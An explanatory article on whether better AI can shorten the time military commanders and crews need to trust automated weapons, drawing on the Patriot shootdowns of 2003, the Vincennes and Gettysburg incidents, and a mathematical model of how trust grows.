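# Commander trust in AI weapons: whether better AI can shorten the time it takes to build

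## What commander trust is and why it is said to delay AI weapons

Commander trust is an officer's expectation that a weapon they are responsible for will do what the situation requires when the outcome is uncertain and matters. Such trust is an issue with any automated weapon, including air defence missiles that are decades old. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it an issue with drones that pick their own targets and with decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or actions to a person who then decides. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, September 2026) reported that US Air Force leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions before they were comfortable with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

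Some analysts expect a long gap, called the trust lag, between the day an AI weapon is technically ready and the day its users rely on it as fully as its performance allows. They argue that commanders and crews learn when to trust a weapon only by working with it, and that this takes about as long with excellent software as with mediocre software.

### Trust, reliance and evidence

Philosophers often reserve the word "trust" for cases where one party believes in the goodwill of another, a sense that doesn't fit weapons well. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) instead define trust in an AI system as having positive expectations of how it will behave. They also note that most definitions involve vulnerability, since trust is needed only when something can go wrong.

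Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is behavior, such as following the system's advice or leaving it in automatic mode. A person can have either without the other. Suppose a ship carries software that labels approaching aircraft as hostile or harmless. It is right 99% of the time over open sea, but only 85% of the time along a coast crowded with airliners. The officer on watch says she trusts it but rechecks every label by hand, so she has trust without reliance. If forty aircraft then appear at once, she has no time to check and follows the labels whether or not she trusts them.

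Her trust is calibrated if it matches how reliable the software is in the situation at hand, high at sea and lower near the coast. It is warranted only if test and combat evidence is strong enough to justify it. Suppose her only evidence is twenty correct labels in a row at sea. Software that errs one time in ten would produce the same run about 12 percent of the time, so she cannot rule out that hers is that unreliable. If she trusts it highly and it is reliable, her trust is calibrated partly by luck. More testing cannot settle the question entirely. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies on autonomous weapons, concludes that nobody can fully assure such a weapon's reliability in operations, because its subsystems interact unpredictably and battle brings situations that no one planned for.

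"Building trust" can therefore mean becoming willing to rely on a weapon, learning when to rely on it, or gathering enough evidence to justify relying on it, and these may take different amounts of time. Balis and O'Neill describe French parachute regiments that lost confidence when the army brought in machines to pack their parachutes. The army made the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute picked at random from those the machine had packed, and the soldiers became willing to rely on the machine again, perhaps within days. They did so without learning in which conditions it might pack badly, and each jump added one successful trial to the evidence.

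### Keeping control, and two kinds of error

A force shows how far it trusts a weapon by how much control it keeps. It can keep a human in the loop, who must approve each engagement, or a human on the loop, where the weapon engages unless that person stops it. Most missile defences can already run with the human on the loop, since an incoming missile may leave even the best operator too little time. Balis and O'Neill stress that these systems do a narrow job and were rigorously tested first. They also cite critics who think the person on the loop may control very little, because that person knows too little about the circumstances or about how the machine arrived at what is on the screen.

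US policy leaves much of this to judgement. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, calls the wording deliberately loose. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) sets out the current military version of the argument that the need for commander trust delays AI weapons.

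People can go wrong with automation in opposite directions. Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or failing to act because the system gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's correct advice in favour of one's own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the cruiser USS Vincennes as a case of aversion. In 1988 its crew shot down an Iranian airliner; by their account the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, put a wrong judgement in its place. (Usage varies. Cools and Maathuis apply "automation bias" to trusting too little as well as too much.)

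Greater accuracy alone may not cure both errors, because a user who almost never sees a mistake stops looking for one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

### Whose trust holds up what

Operators work the system, and their trust in it determines whether they accept each label, override it or waste time checking it. The commander decides whether the crew uses the system at all and in what mode, and is accountable for the result. The institution that tests and certifies the weapon determines whether it reaches a unit and what the unit knows about its limits.

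A commander who doubts an AI system can keep subordinates from gaining experience with it. A defence official told Steckler that during the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis of Yemen in 2024, one warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The delay may have been prudent, but it meant that the crew could not learn how the update worked in action and the captain would have no better grounds for deciding later.

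Certification also takes time. American law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned naval helicopter, first flew about a year after the Navy awarded the contract in 2012, then spent six years in development and assessment before the Navy was cleared to operate it. A force can shorten this time by testing less. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to its testing office's staff and 80 percent to its budget. Steckler argues against cutting the office so deeply, partly because commanders may be less willing to accept weapons backed by less evidence.

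Testers and soldiers may mean different things by a trustworthy weapon. An article in War on the Rocks contrasts a definition based on technical assurance with the one operators use. The technical definition could lead to heavy spending on systems that never fully enter service, while operators judge equipment by whether people adopt it and whether it holds up in the field. Balis and O'Neill also consider the trust of political leaders and the public. They divide trust into five points: the purpose for which a force uses AI, the data, the processing, the outputs and the surrounding organisation, which they consider the hardest. They multiply the five, so zero trust at any one point makes the total zero. Because they give no scale for measuring them, the formula is best read as a warning that an excellent algorithm cannot make up for a headquarters unable to use it.

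Weapons can sit idle for reasons other than a lag in trust. The US Army spent about a decade trying to pair its Shadow drone with Apache attack helicopters, but some units left the drones behind when they deployed. According to Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, the Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apaches could handle. The crews relied on it very little, which was about right given those limits. Rules can also hold back a weapon that everybody trusts. Pilots described waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

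### The argument for delay

Set out in steps, the claim runs as follows.

1. A weapon yields its full value only if its users rely on it.
2. They learn when to rely on it by operating it.
3. That experience accumulates at the pace of human operations.
4. So better AI does not shorten the delay.

The first premise is the least disputed. Balis and O'Neill recall that NASA fitted its early Mars rovers with autonomous abilities but underused them for fear of a failure. It kept large teams of engineers to manage the rovers in detail, and so got only part of the benefit of their autonomy.

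Most of the material for the second and third comes from Balis and O'Neill. They write that trust grows with familiarity as long as the experience is good. A financial firm gets that experience all day because every trade tests the algorithm. Armed forces fight rarely, and the effects of a decision may take a long time to appear and are then hard to separate from the effects of other causes. Exercises help but only approximate combat.

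Software that plans or predicts gives commanders even less useful feedback. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College commentary, points out that an operator can in principle check whether a machine has identified a vehicle correctly. A plan can't be checked this way, because one that failed may have been the best available, and one that succeeded may have relied on a spurious correlation. A commander could use such a system for years and still have trouble saying what they had learned about it.

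The conclusion is stronger than the claims in the sources. Balis and O'Neill say that trust depends on more than performance, which implies that performance still matters. Steckler writes that the pace of human evaluators limits the validation of autonomous systems "as much" as the speed of technical advance. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the four steps, that users need roughly the same amount of experience however good the weapon is. If users needed half as much practice with a better weapon, the delay would shrink even if operations went no faster.

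The remedy people usually propose first, better performance, is meant to undermine that assumption and, through it, premise 2. If a weapon hardly ever errs, its users have little to learn about when to overrule it. However, the finding about constantly accurate aids suggests that users will be least prepared for the few errors that remain. Explanations address premise 2 more directly. If a system can show why it labelled an aircraft hostile, an operator might be able to judge the label on its merits without first watching the system succeed and fail hundreds of times. Balis and O'Neill are cautious about this remedy because an explanation of a decision can be convincing but false.

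Staged deployment targets premise 3. A weapon is fielded in steps, from simulation and exercises to limited and then full use, giving it more authority at each step. If practice in a simulator carries over to combat, crews can gain experience without waiting for a war. None of the three remedies addresses premise 1.

### Rival views

The argument for delay is a special case of a wider position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, more than progress in the technology will. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they think the human limits can change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery but leave clinical trials as slow as before, so they would next ask whether the trials could go faster too. Someone taking the same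 approach to weapons would accept premise 3 as a description of how armies work now, then look for ways to make it false.

They contrast this with "technological determinism", the belief that a superintelligent AI would overcome such obstacles. They attribute this belief to many heads of AI companies, and link to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as an example of the prediction that a century's progress will fit into a few years. On the military side, Steckler names Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Hegseth declares in his AI strategy that AI will redefine military affairs within a decade, and Schmidt has compared AI's effect on war to that of nuclear weapons.

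An argument about trust would support those forecasts of the size and speed of the change. It is roughly that people adopt a tool quickly once it plainly works, that capable AI can generate its own practice, and that war shortens the trial period. ARTUµ, an algorithm that controlled the sensors and tactical navigation of a US Air Force U-2 spy plane in December 2020, had gone through more than a million simulated training runs in little over a month. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks, and a soldier there told Steckler that "we simply stop using it" if something goes bad.

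Both examples have limits. The million runs trained only the algorithm, so they are relevant to premise 3 only if simulators can do something similar for people. The soldier was talking about drones cheap enough to throw away, most of them flown by human pilots. Steckler doubts that the same approach would suit expensive autonomous weapons, where learning by trial and error could mean losing a ship.

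Other critics think the danger is the opposite of the forecast delay, because people rely on AI too soon. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics complained that AI targeting could move faster than humans can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Another article in War on the Rocks observes that operators list many reasons for distrusting AI, but research on how people behave with new software often finds that they trust it too much. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point warns that commanders as well as soldiers may shift responsibility onto a system without noticing, telling themselves that it recommended or confirmed their choice.

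Pfaff cites the strongest version of this argument, from the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who say that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable because users stay alert when a system fails often. People who hold this view most often cite laboratory experiments on automation bias and the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. If they are right, crews will switch a new weapon to automatic early, and the trust lag will look short if it is measured only by when they make that switch. Crews would only then begin the slow process of learning when to switch it back.

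## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and later air defence accidents

Critics of over-reliance most often cite accidents involving Patriot, a US Army missile system that destroys aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer labels each one, for example as a friendly aircraft or an incoming missile. A small crew in a van sees the labels as symbols on a screen. The crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

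During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units fought 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, but in the other two, Patriots destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Army's chief of air defence then asked the Army Research Laboratory how this had happened. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist there, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the accidents to choices the Army had made over the previous two decades.

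### From forbidden mode to default

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted a very high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is much more likely. Hawley's early studies suggested that Patriot's algorithms were too "brittle" to use automatically against aircraft, meaning that they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. Automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use that mode.

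The Army had well-calibrated guidance on when to rely on the weapon before any crew used it in combat. This counts against the premise that people learn when to rely on a weapon only by operating it. Combat then made the Army's judgement of when to rely on the weapon less accurate.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles flew too fast for Patriot crews to manage each step of an engagement, so the crews switched to automatic mode. This appeared to work superbly, and the Army announced that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the Army then cut its estimate to 79 percent over Saudi Arabia and 40 percent over Israel, and the General Accounting Office later put successes at 9 percent of the Scuds that Patriots tried to engage. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that a 1992 congressional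 investigation credited Patriot with no more than four of 47. The true figure is still in dispute, but the Army had become confident in the weapon before it knew how well it had performed.

Even a perfect record against Scuds would have shown that Patriot could hit missiles but given very little evidence about whether it would fire on friendly aircraft. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from 1991 of close calls in automatic mode, when the system misidentified friendly aircraft. None ended in a shootdown, and the Army did not act on the reports.

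The Army put less experienced people in Patriot crews and gave them less training. Tests in the following years repeatedly found wrongly labelled tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting weapons to their users, found that information about these errors was not included in operator training or tactical procedures. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, and nobody tested whether they could. Meanwhile, Patriot units taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that by 2002 Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

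In 1992, about a decade before the accidents, Hawley read the existing research on people and automation, decided that the Army was heading for trouble, and wrote a paper saying so. He failed to persuade the officials who developed the system and its training. After the accidents, a warrant officer from the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own account, and the paper was not published until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily judge how specific the prediction was. Hawley writes that specialists like him can foresee what kinds of error will occur, but not when or how many.

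### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery fired on an RAF Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the battery's computer labelled the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The rules allowed the battery's crew to fire in self-defence.

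Several things had gone wrong at once. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the few types Iraq might have, so they were loose enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the cockpit showed no warning. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry found that the battery crew had about a minute to decide, although Hawley puts it at under ten seconds. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. They had been trained to trust the system and had little practice in spotting false alarms.

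The ministry says the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they decided to fire and did not merely fail to stop the machine. Kahn and her co-authors also write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong label. Keeping a human in the loop gives little protection if they have learned to confirm whatever appears on the screen. Hawley went further in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), writing that extensive automation with poorly trained operators can amount to a fully automated system.

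After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without being able to shoot. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from battalion headquarters, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached where the missile should have been, and detected an F/A-18 instead. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

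US Central Command, which ran the war, published a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it said that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. Each report made the others "increasingly confident", and the centre then ordered two missiles launched. If Hawley is right that nobody at headquarters meant to fire, the director needed a clearer indication of the batteries' mode. But if the launch was deliberate, as Central Command says, the crews needed information from a source other than another Patriot.

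Agreement between Patriot batteries was weak evidence that a missile track was real. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks. One cause could therefore produce the same error on several screens, and a crew that didn't know this would have taken a second battery's report as confirmation.

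According to Hawley, commanders' growing distrust of Patriot helped cause the F/A-18 shootdown. They were right to become more cautious, but their distrust did not help them predict how the system would behave, and the workaround they adopted as a precaution was safe only as long as everyone remembered which mode the batteries were in.

### How well the case fits Hawley's conclusion

Hawley concludes that trust in a system like Patriot "must be developed incrementally on the basis of experience" and always depends on the situation. He thinks crews need hands-on practice with difficult cases to learn when they can accept Patriot's labels and when to check them more closely. On this view, they would still need that practice if the software were better.

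The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a "substantial success". It also counted about 41,000 coalition sorties during the war, against nine engagements of enemy missiles. Patriot's two wrongful shootdowns amounted to roughly one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements. Friendly flights so outnumbered missiles that even a tiny error rate per flight produced a high error rate per engagement. The same software would have deserved much more trust in the heavy missile attack for which engineers had designed the automatic mode, with few friendly aircraft about.

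These figures are rough, because some sorties never came near a Patriot while others passed several, and 11 engagements are far too few to establish how reliable the weapon was. But by the same arithmetic, better technology deserves more credit than Hawley gives it. If the error rate had been one-tenth as high, the expected number of wrongful shootdowns would have been 0.2 beside nine good engagements, or about 2 percent of the total. The crews' near-complete trust would then have been nearly right, even if they had learned nothing.

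The board's findings also leave more room for technical remedies. The board identified three shortfalls: IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises; Patriot batteries had no adequate picture of the airspace shared with other forces; and Patriot ran largely automatically, with operators trained to trust its software. Only the third concerns trust, and on that point the board agreed with Hawley that operators needed more control. A working IFF would have saved the Tornado whatever the Patriot crew believed about their computer, since the British inquiry found that an IFF reply would have stopped Patriot from mislabelling the aircraft.

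The case fits slow calibration much better than reluctance as an explanation for delays in building trust. Crews had been told for seven years not to use automatic mode, but that restraint ended in their first war. They had not learned when to override the system in the 12 years between the wars. Experience in Hawley's sense is evidently not the same as time in service. Major General Michael Vane, the air defence chief who asked for the review, described a crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", so operators spent almost all of their time learning to expect that nothing would go wrong.

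Crews could also have learned without operating the weapon. Testers already knew about the wrong labels, so trainers could have told crews about them and rehearsed false alarms in a simulator. It is less certain that this would have been enough, given what happened when the Army tried it after 2003.

Accident reports cannot show how common over-trust is, because they cover only failures. A commander who leaves a good weapon switched off seldom causes an event that leads to an inquiry, so reluctance could be more common than over-trust and the accident record would look much the same. The reports also lack a comparison group. The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot fire units in 2003, and many of their crews must have had similar training and similar faith in the system without shooting at friendly aircraft. Nobody counted how many of them overruled a wrong label in time. The inquiries establish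 that over-trust was present before both shootdowns, but not how much it raised the odds.

### After the accidents

Army Patriot units operate under Air Force control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that approval. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that by luck there were no more missiles to shoot at. In 2017 he reported that the Air Force still had to approve every Patriot shot.

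A failure caused partly by too much trust led to years of restricted use, and one accident can lengthen the trust lag for a whole class of weapon. Most of the people who lost confidence were outside the Patriot crews. Pilots had reason to worry because, as Ding notes, Patriot radars frequently locked on to friendly aircraft. Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a US F-16 pilot responded to one such lock by firing a missile at the battery, causing no casualties. How much of the later restriction counts as lag depends on the target. The restriction was probably too tight for ballistic missiles, but for aircraft in a crowded sky it may have been close to what the system's performance justified.

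Engineers fixed the problem with the standby arrangement by adding a control called Weapon Safe, which keeps the launchers ready but stops the system from engaging a target until an operator explicitly consents. Operators did not need years of experience to benefit from it.

Training was harder to change. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's labels. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley's team watched a unit prepare to test new software written largely to fix the problems seen in the war. The unit completed its training events but missed its performance objectives. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. More than a decade after the war, he still reported similar errors in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

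The upgrade had also increased what crews needed to know. Army evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of its operators than the training standard provided for, and the Pentagon's chief weapons tester said much the same about a later Patriot test. This is the most direct evidence in the Patriot history against the idea that better software shortens the time needed to build trust. However, these upgrades added complexity along with improvements. An upgrade that only made the labels more accurate might have shortened that time.

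The time needed for calibration also depended on choices that had little to do with software. Hawley's team showed an operational unit a different style of training, based on repeated practice on hard cases under expert instructors, and it got good results. The Army let units buy the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the method. Hawley writes that research on expertise suggests an operator needs several years of full-time work to become merely competent at such a job, and that the personnel system moved people on before then. If so, part of the delay comes from posting policy, which an army could change, rather than from a fixed human limit.

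### Earlier causes in software and service policy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks the way the military buys software makes some accidents likely long before anyone reaches the battlefield, so explanations centred on crews begin too late. Traditionally, officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it near the end. By then a confusing display or a known fault may be too expensive to change. Engineers call this sequence a waterfall process because information flows in only one direction.

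Ding's clearest illustration is a Patriot failure from the Gulf War. A Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after a timing error in Patriot's software had built up over a long period of continuous running. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The failure occurred because the developers did not know how crews used the weapon, and changing how much the crew trusted it would not have fixed the timing error.

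Ding argues that even experienced operators in 2003 would have had too little time and information to overrule Patriot reliably. The known faults in IFF and in the labelling of anti-radiation missiles support him. The false track in the F/A-18 case supports him less, and he concedes that developers would have struggled to foresee it. Hawley complains about the same one-way process, so the two disagree mainly about how much a better crew could have prevented.

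Ding's theory would be stronger with a fairer test. He compares three accidents with one success, the scheduling software that the US Air Force used for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an outage within 12 hours. But a scheduling tool used for 17 days is not much like a missile system, as Ding partly acknowledges, and his cases include no weapon that was developed through a waterfall process and performed safely. If he is right, though, involving operators early could let them do some of their learning during development, so that crews would know more about a weapon when it arrived.

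Service policy also seems to have mattered. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships. Both can identify tracks, recommend targets and run with a human only supervising. The Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default and trained crews through rote drills. On Navy ships, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that IFF might be malfunctioning.

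The two services gave similar machines very different amounts of authority, which suggests that performance alone did not determine how much people relied on them. The comparison is loose, because the services faced different threats and each has had serious accidents. The Army's own record is better evidence. In less than 20 years, the Army went from forbidding Patriot's automatic mode to making it standard. Unlike the crews' understanding, the policy could change without anyone acquiring new skill.

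### USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

The Navy's preference for human judgement did not prevent the worst accident in this group. In July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came only about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

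The reading of this case as algorithm aversion depends on the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which the 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues also makes. Ding's summary of the official investigation, known as the Fogarty report, is narrower and says that Aegis supplied accurate data, including altitudes that showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending. Supplying accurate altitudes is different from correctly identifying the aircraft, and the difference affects how to classify the error, which counts as aversion only if the crew understood the system's output.

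The crew may never have understood what Aegis was showing them. The display didn't indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes taken at different moments, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. Some analysts think the crew mistook the shrinking distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude. In another reconstruction, Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Sailors who asked about the old number would have received correct information about the wrong aircraft. In either case, the crew had trouble interpreting the system's information, and trusting Aegis more would not have helped them.

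Official reports can make this kind of cause hard to see, because they contain much more evidence about crews than about the designs the crews had to work with. Ding counted more than 70 references to the ship's captain in the Navy's 153-page report and none to RCA. He adds that the officers who staff such inquiries tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at U.S. Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile destroyed it, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship's operators had mistaken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blamed too little joint training, weak cohesion across the strike group and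 the failure of the captain's team to challenge mistakes forcefully.

The full investigation found that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Its IFF had failed repeatedly, as had Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The IFF was not working properly that night either, but the sailors on duty did not know. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new watch had taken over while the jets were returning and that nobody had told its members about the fault. Air Force Times quotes the investigators as describing an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. The captain decided to fire, and the group's watch officer gave no order to stop until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

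Experience of how well IFF usually works would not have protected this crew, and may have misled them, because they needed to know its condition that night. The Tornado's crew had the same problem 21 years earlier, when their IFF had failed and nothing warned them. The British commander who reviewed that accident recommended a cockpit alarm for every way the equipment could fail. Such an alarm can correct a user's trust in seconds, and it is one of the few improvements in this history that would clearly have sped up calibration.

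More capable equipment in general did not have that effect. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes Gettysburg as the most advanced operational ship of its class after a long modernisation. But the ship is a poor test of what excellent technology can do, because some of its technology was faulty. The Navy found that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships well beyond this one. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives, so if results improve, it will be hard to tell whether the software or the training was responsible.

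In a more recent case, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack on the night of 1 March 2026, Washington time. All six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences and described the cause as under investigation. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed press reports, based on unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the shots, not a Patriot battery. The case may therefore have little to do with trust in automated missile systems.

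## Models of how trust grows and how much evidence would justify it

The Patriot inquiries found that crews trusted their weapon too much, but could not trace how that trust had grown from one engagement to the next or determine how much trust the weapon's history justified. Psychologists model the growth of trust with equations that they fit to people's reports of their own trust as they work with a machine. Statisticians have a much older method for working out what a run of successes proves. Both help test the assumption behind the argument for delay, that users need about the same amount of experience however good the weapon is.

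### A model of growing trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built their model around three findings from earlier experiments. People's trust at any moment depends heavily on their trust the moment before, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it settles down as they keep using the same machine. Guo and Yang express trust as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and update it after every task:

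trust = (a + successes × s) / (a + b + successes × s + failures × f)

The values of a and b describe the person before the first task. Someone with a high a starts out favourable, and someone with a high b starts out doubtful. If both are high, the person has firm opinions and needs a lot of experience to change them. The weights s and f are how much each success and each failure counts. (Strictly, Guo and Yang treat trust as a Beta distribution, a spread of likely values between 0 and 1, and the formula gives its average.)

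In this example with invented numbers, an officer starts with a = b = 5, which makes the initial trust 0.5. Each success counts 1 and each failure counts 2, and the officer will rely on the system once trust reaches 0.8. The table gives the number of encounters needed to reach that level if successes and failures occur in exactly the expected proportions.

| Reliability of the system | Encounters until trust reaches 0.8 | Level at which trust settles |
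|---|---|---|
| 85% | never | 0.74 |
| 90% | 150 | 0.82 |
| 95% | 28 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 17 | 0.98 |
| No failures | 15 | 1.00 |

An improvement from 90 to 99 percent cuts the wait from 150 encounters to 17, but even perfect AI would leave a wait of 15, which no further improvement in the software could shorten. The assumption behind the argument for delay is therefore badly wrong for a mediocre system but nearly right for a very good one.

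The figure of 150 depends heavily on the officer's target. At 90 percent reliability, trust settles at 0.82, barely above the target, so it rises very slowly as it nears the target. With a target of 0.75, the officer would need 34 encounters at 90 percent reliability, 11 at 99 percent and 10 with no failures. By chance, about one officer in five would see no failure in the first 15 encounters with the 90 percent system, and would start relying on it as soon as if it were perfect.

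How long 15 encounters take depends on what counts as an encounter. A ship's crew may see 15 aircraft labels in one watch, but a crew that learned only from live engagements might need years to reach 15.

### What could lower the floor

An officer needs at least (4b − a) / s encounters to reach the trust target of 0.8. This minimum depends only on what the officer believed beforehand and how much the officer learns from each success, not on any property of the weapon.

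An endorsement from a respected colleague might count for as much as five successes, raising a from 5 to 10 and lowering the floor from 15 to 10. Training officers to recognise hard cases might make each success more informative; if it doubled s, the floor would fall from 15 to 8. Firm opinions raise the floor. An officer with a = b = 50 also starts at 0.5, but would need 150 flawless encounters to reach 0.8.

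Endorsement makes people willing to rely on a weapon sooner, whether or not the weapon deserves it. If endorsement raised a to 20, the officer's trust would start at 0.8 with no experience of the weapon. With the 85 percent system, trust would fall towards 0.74 as failures accumulated, and the officer would have relied on the system too much in the meantime. Guo and Yang did not test endorsement or training, so the sizes of these effects are guesses.

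### How well the model fits

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had each spent about an hour on a simulated surveillance task. Participants steered four drones with a joystick and checked the drones' images for threats. These two jobs had separate displays, and participants could see only one at a time. The drones' threat alerts were 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable. After each of 100 trials, participants reported how much they trusted the alerts.

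The model's typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The error was this low partly because the model used each person's first ten reports, and then one in every ten, to correct its estimates. With one report in every 25, the error rose to 0.085. The researchers also removed behavioural data, such as how often people intervened, from the older models so that all three worked from the drones' record alone.

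The model also does not describe everyone, which is easy to miss in the averages. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three types. Most adjusted their trust roughly as the formula predicts, but "oscillators" swung between higher and lower trust, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust whatever the drones did. Four of the 39 reported almost no trust throughout. If some commanders are like them, neither better software nor more practice will win their trust soon enough to be useful.

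The model describes fairly well how stated trust changes for many people over an hour of low-stakes work. It supports the table above less strongly, because nobody in the experiment used a system that was more than 90 percent reliable, and the floor appears only above that level. Participants also learned immediately whether each alert was right, which commanders in war often do not.

A single number for trust cannot capture calibration either. The ship's software in the earlier example is right 99 percent of the time over open sea and 85 percent of the time near the coast. Suppose it handles 90 aircraft at sea and ten near the coast. An officer who combines all 100 ends up with trust of about 0.91, which is too low for the sea and too high for the coast. The officer could keep a separate tally for each place, but the coastal tally would grow only a ninth as fast as the sea tally.

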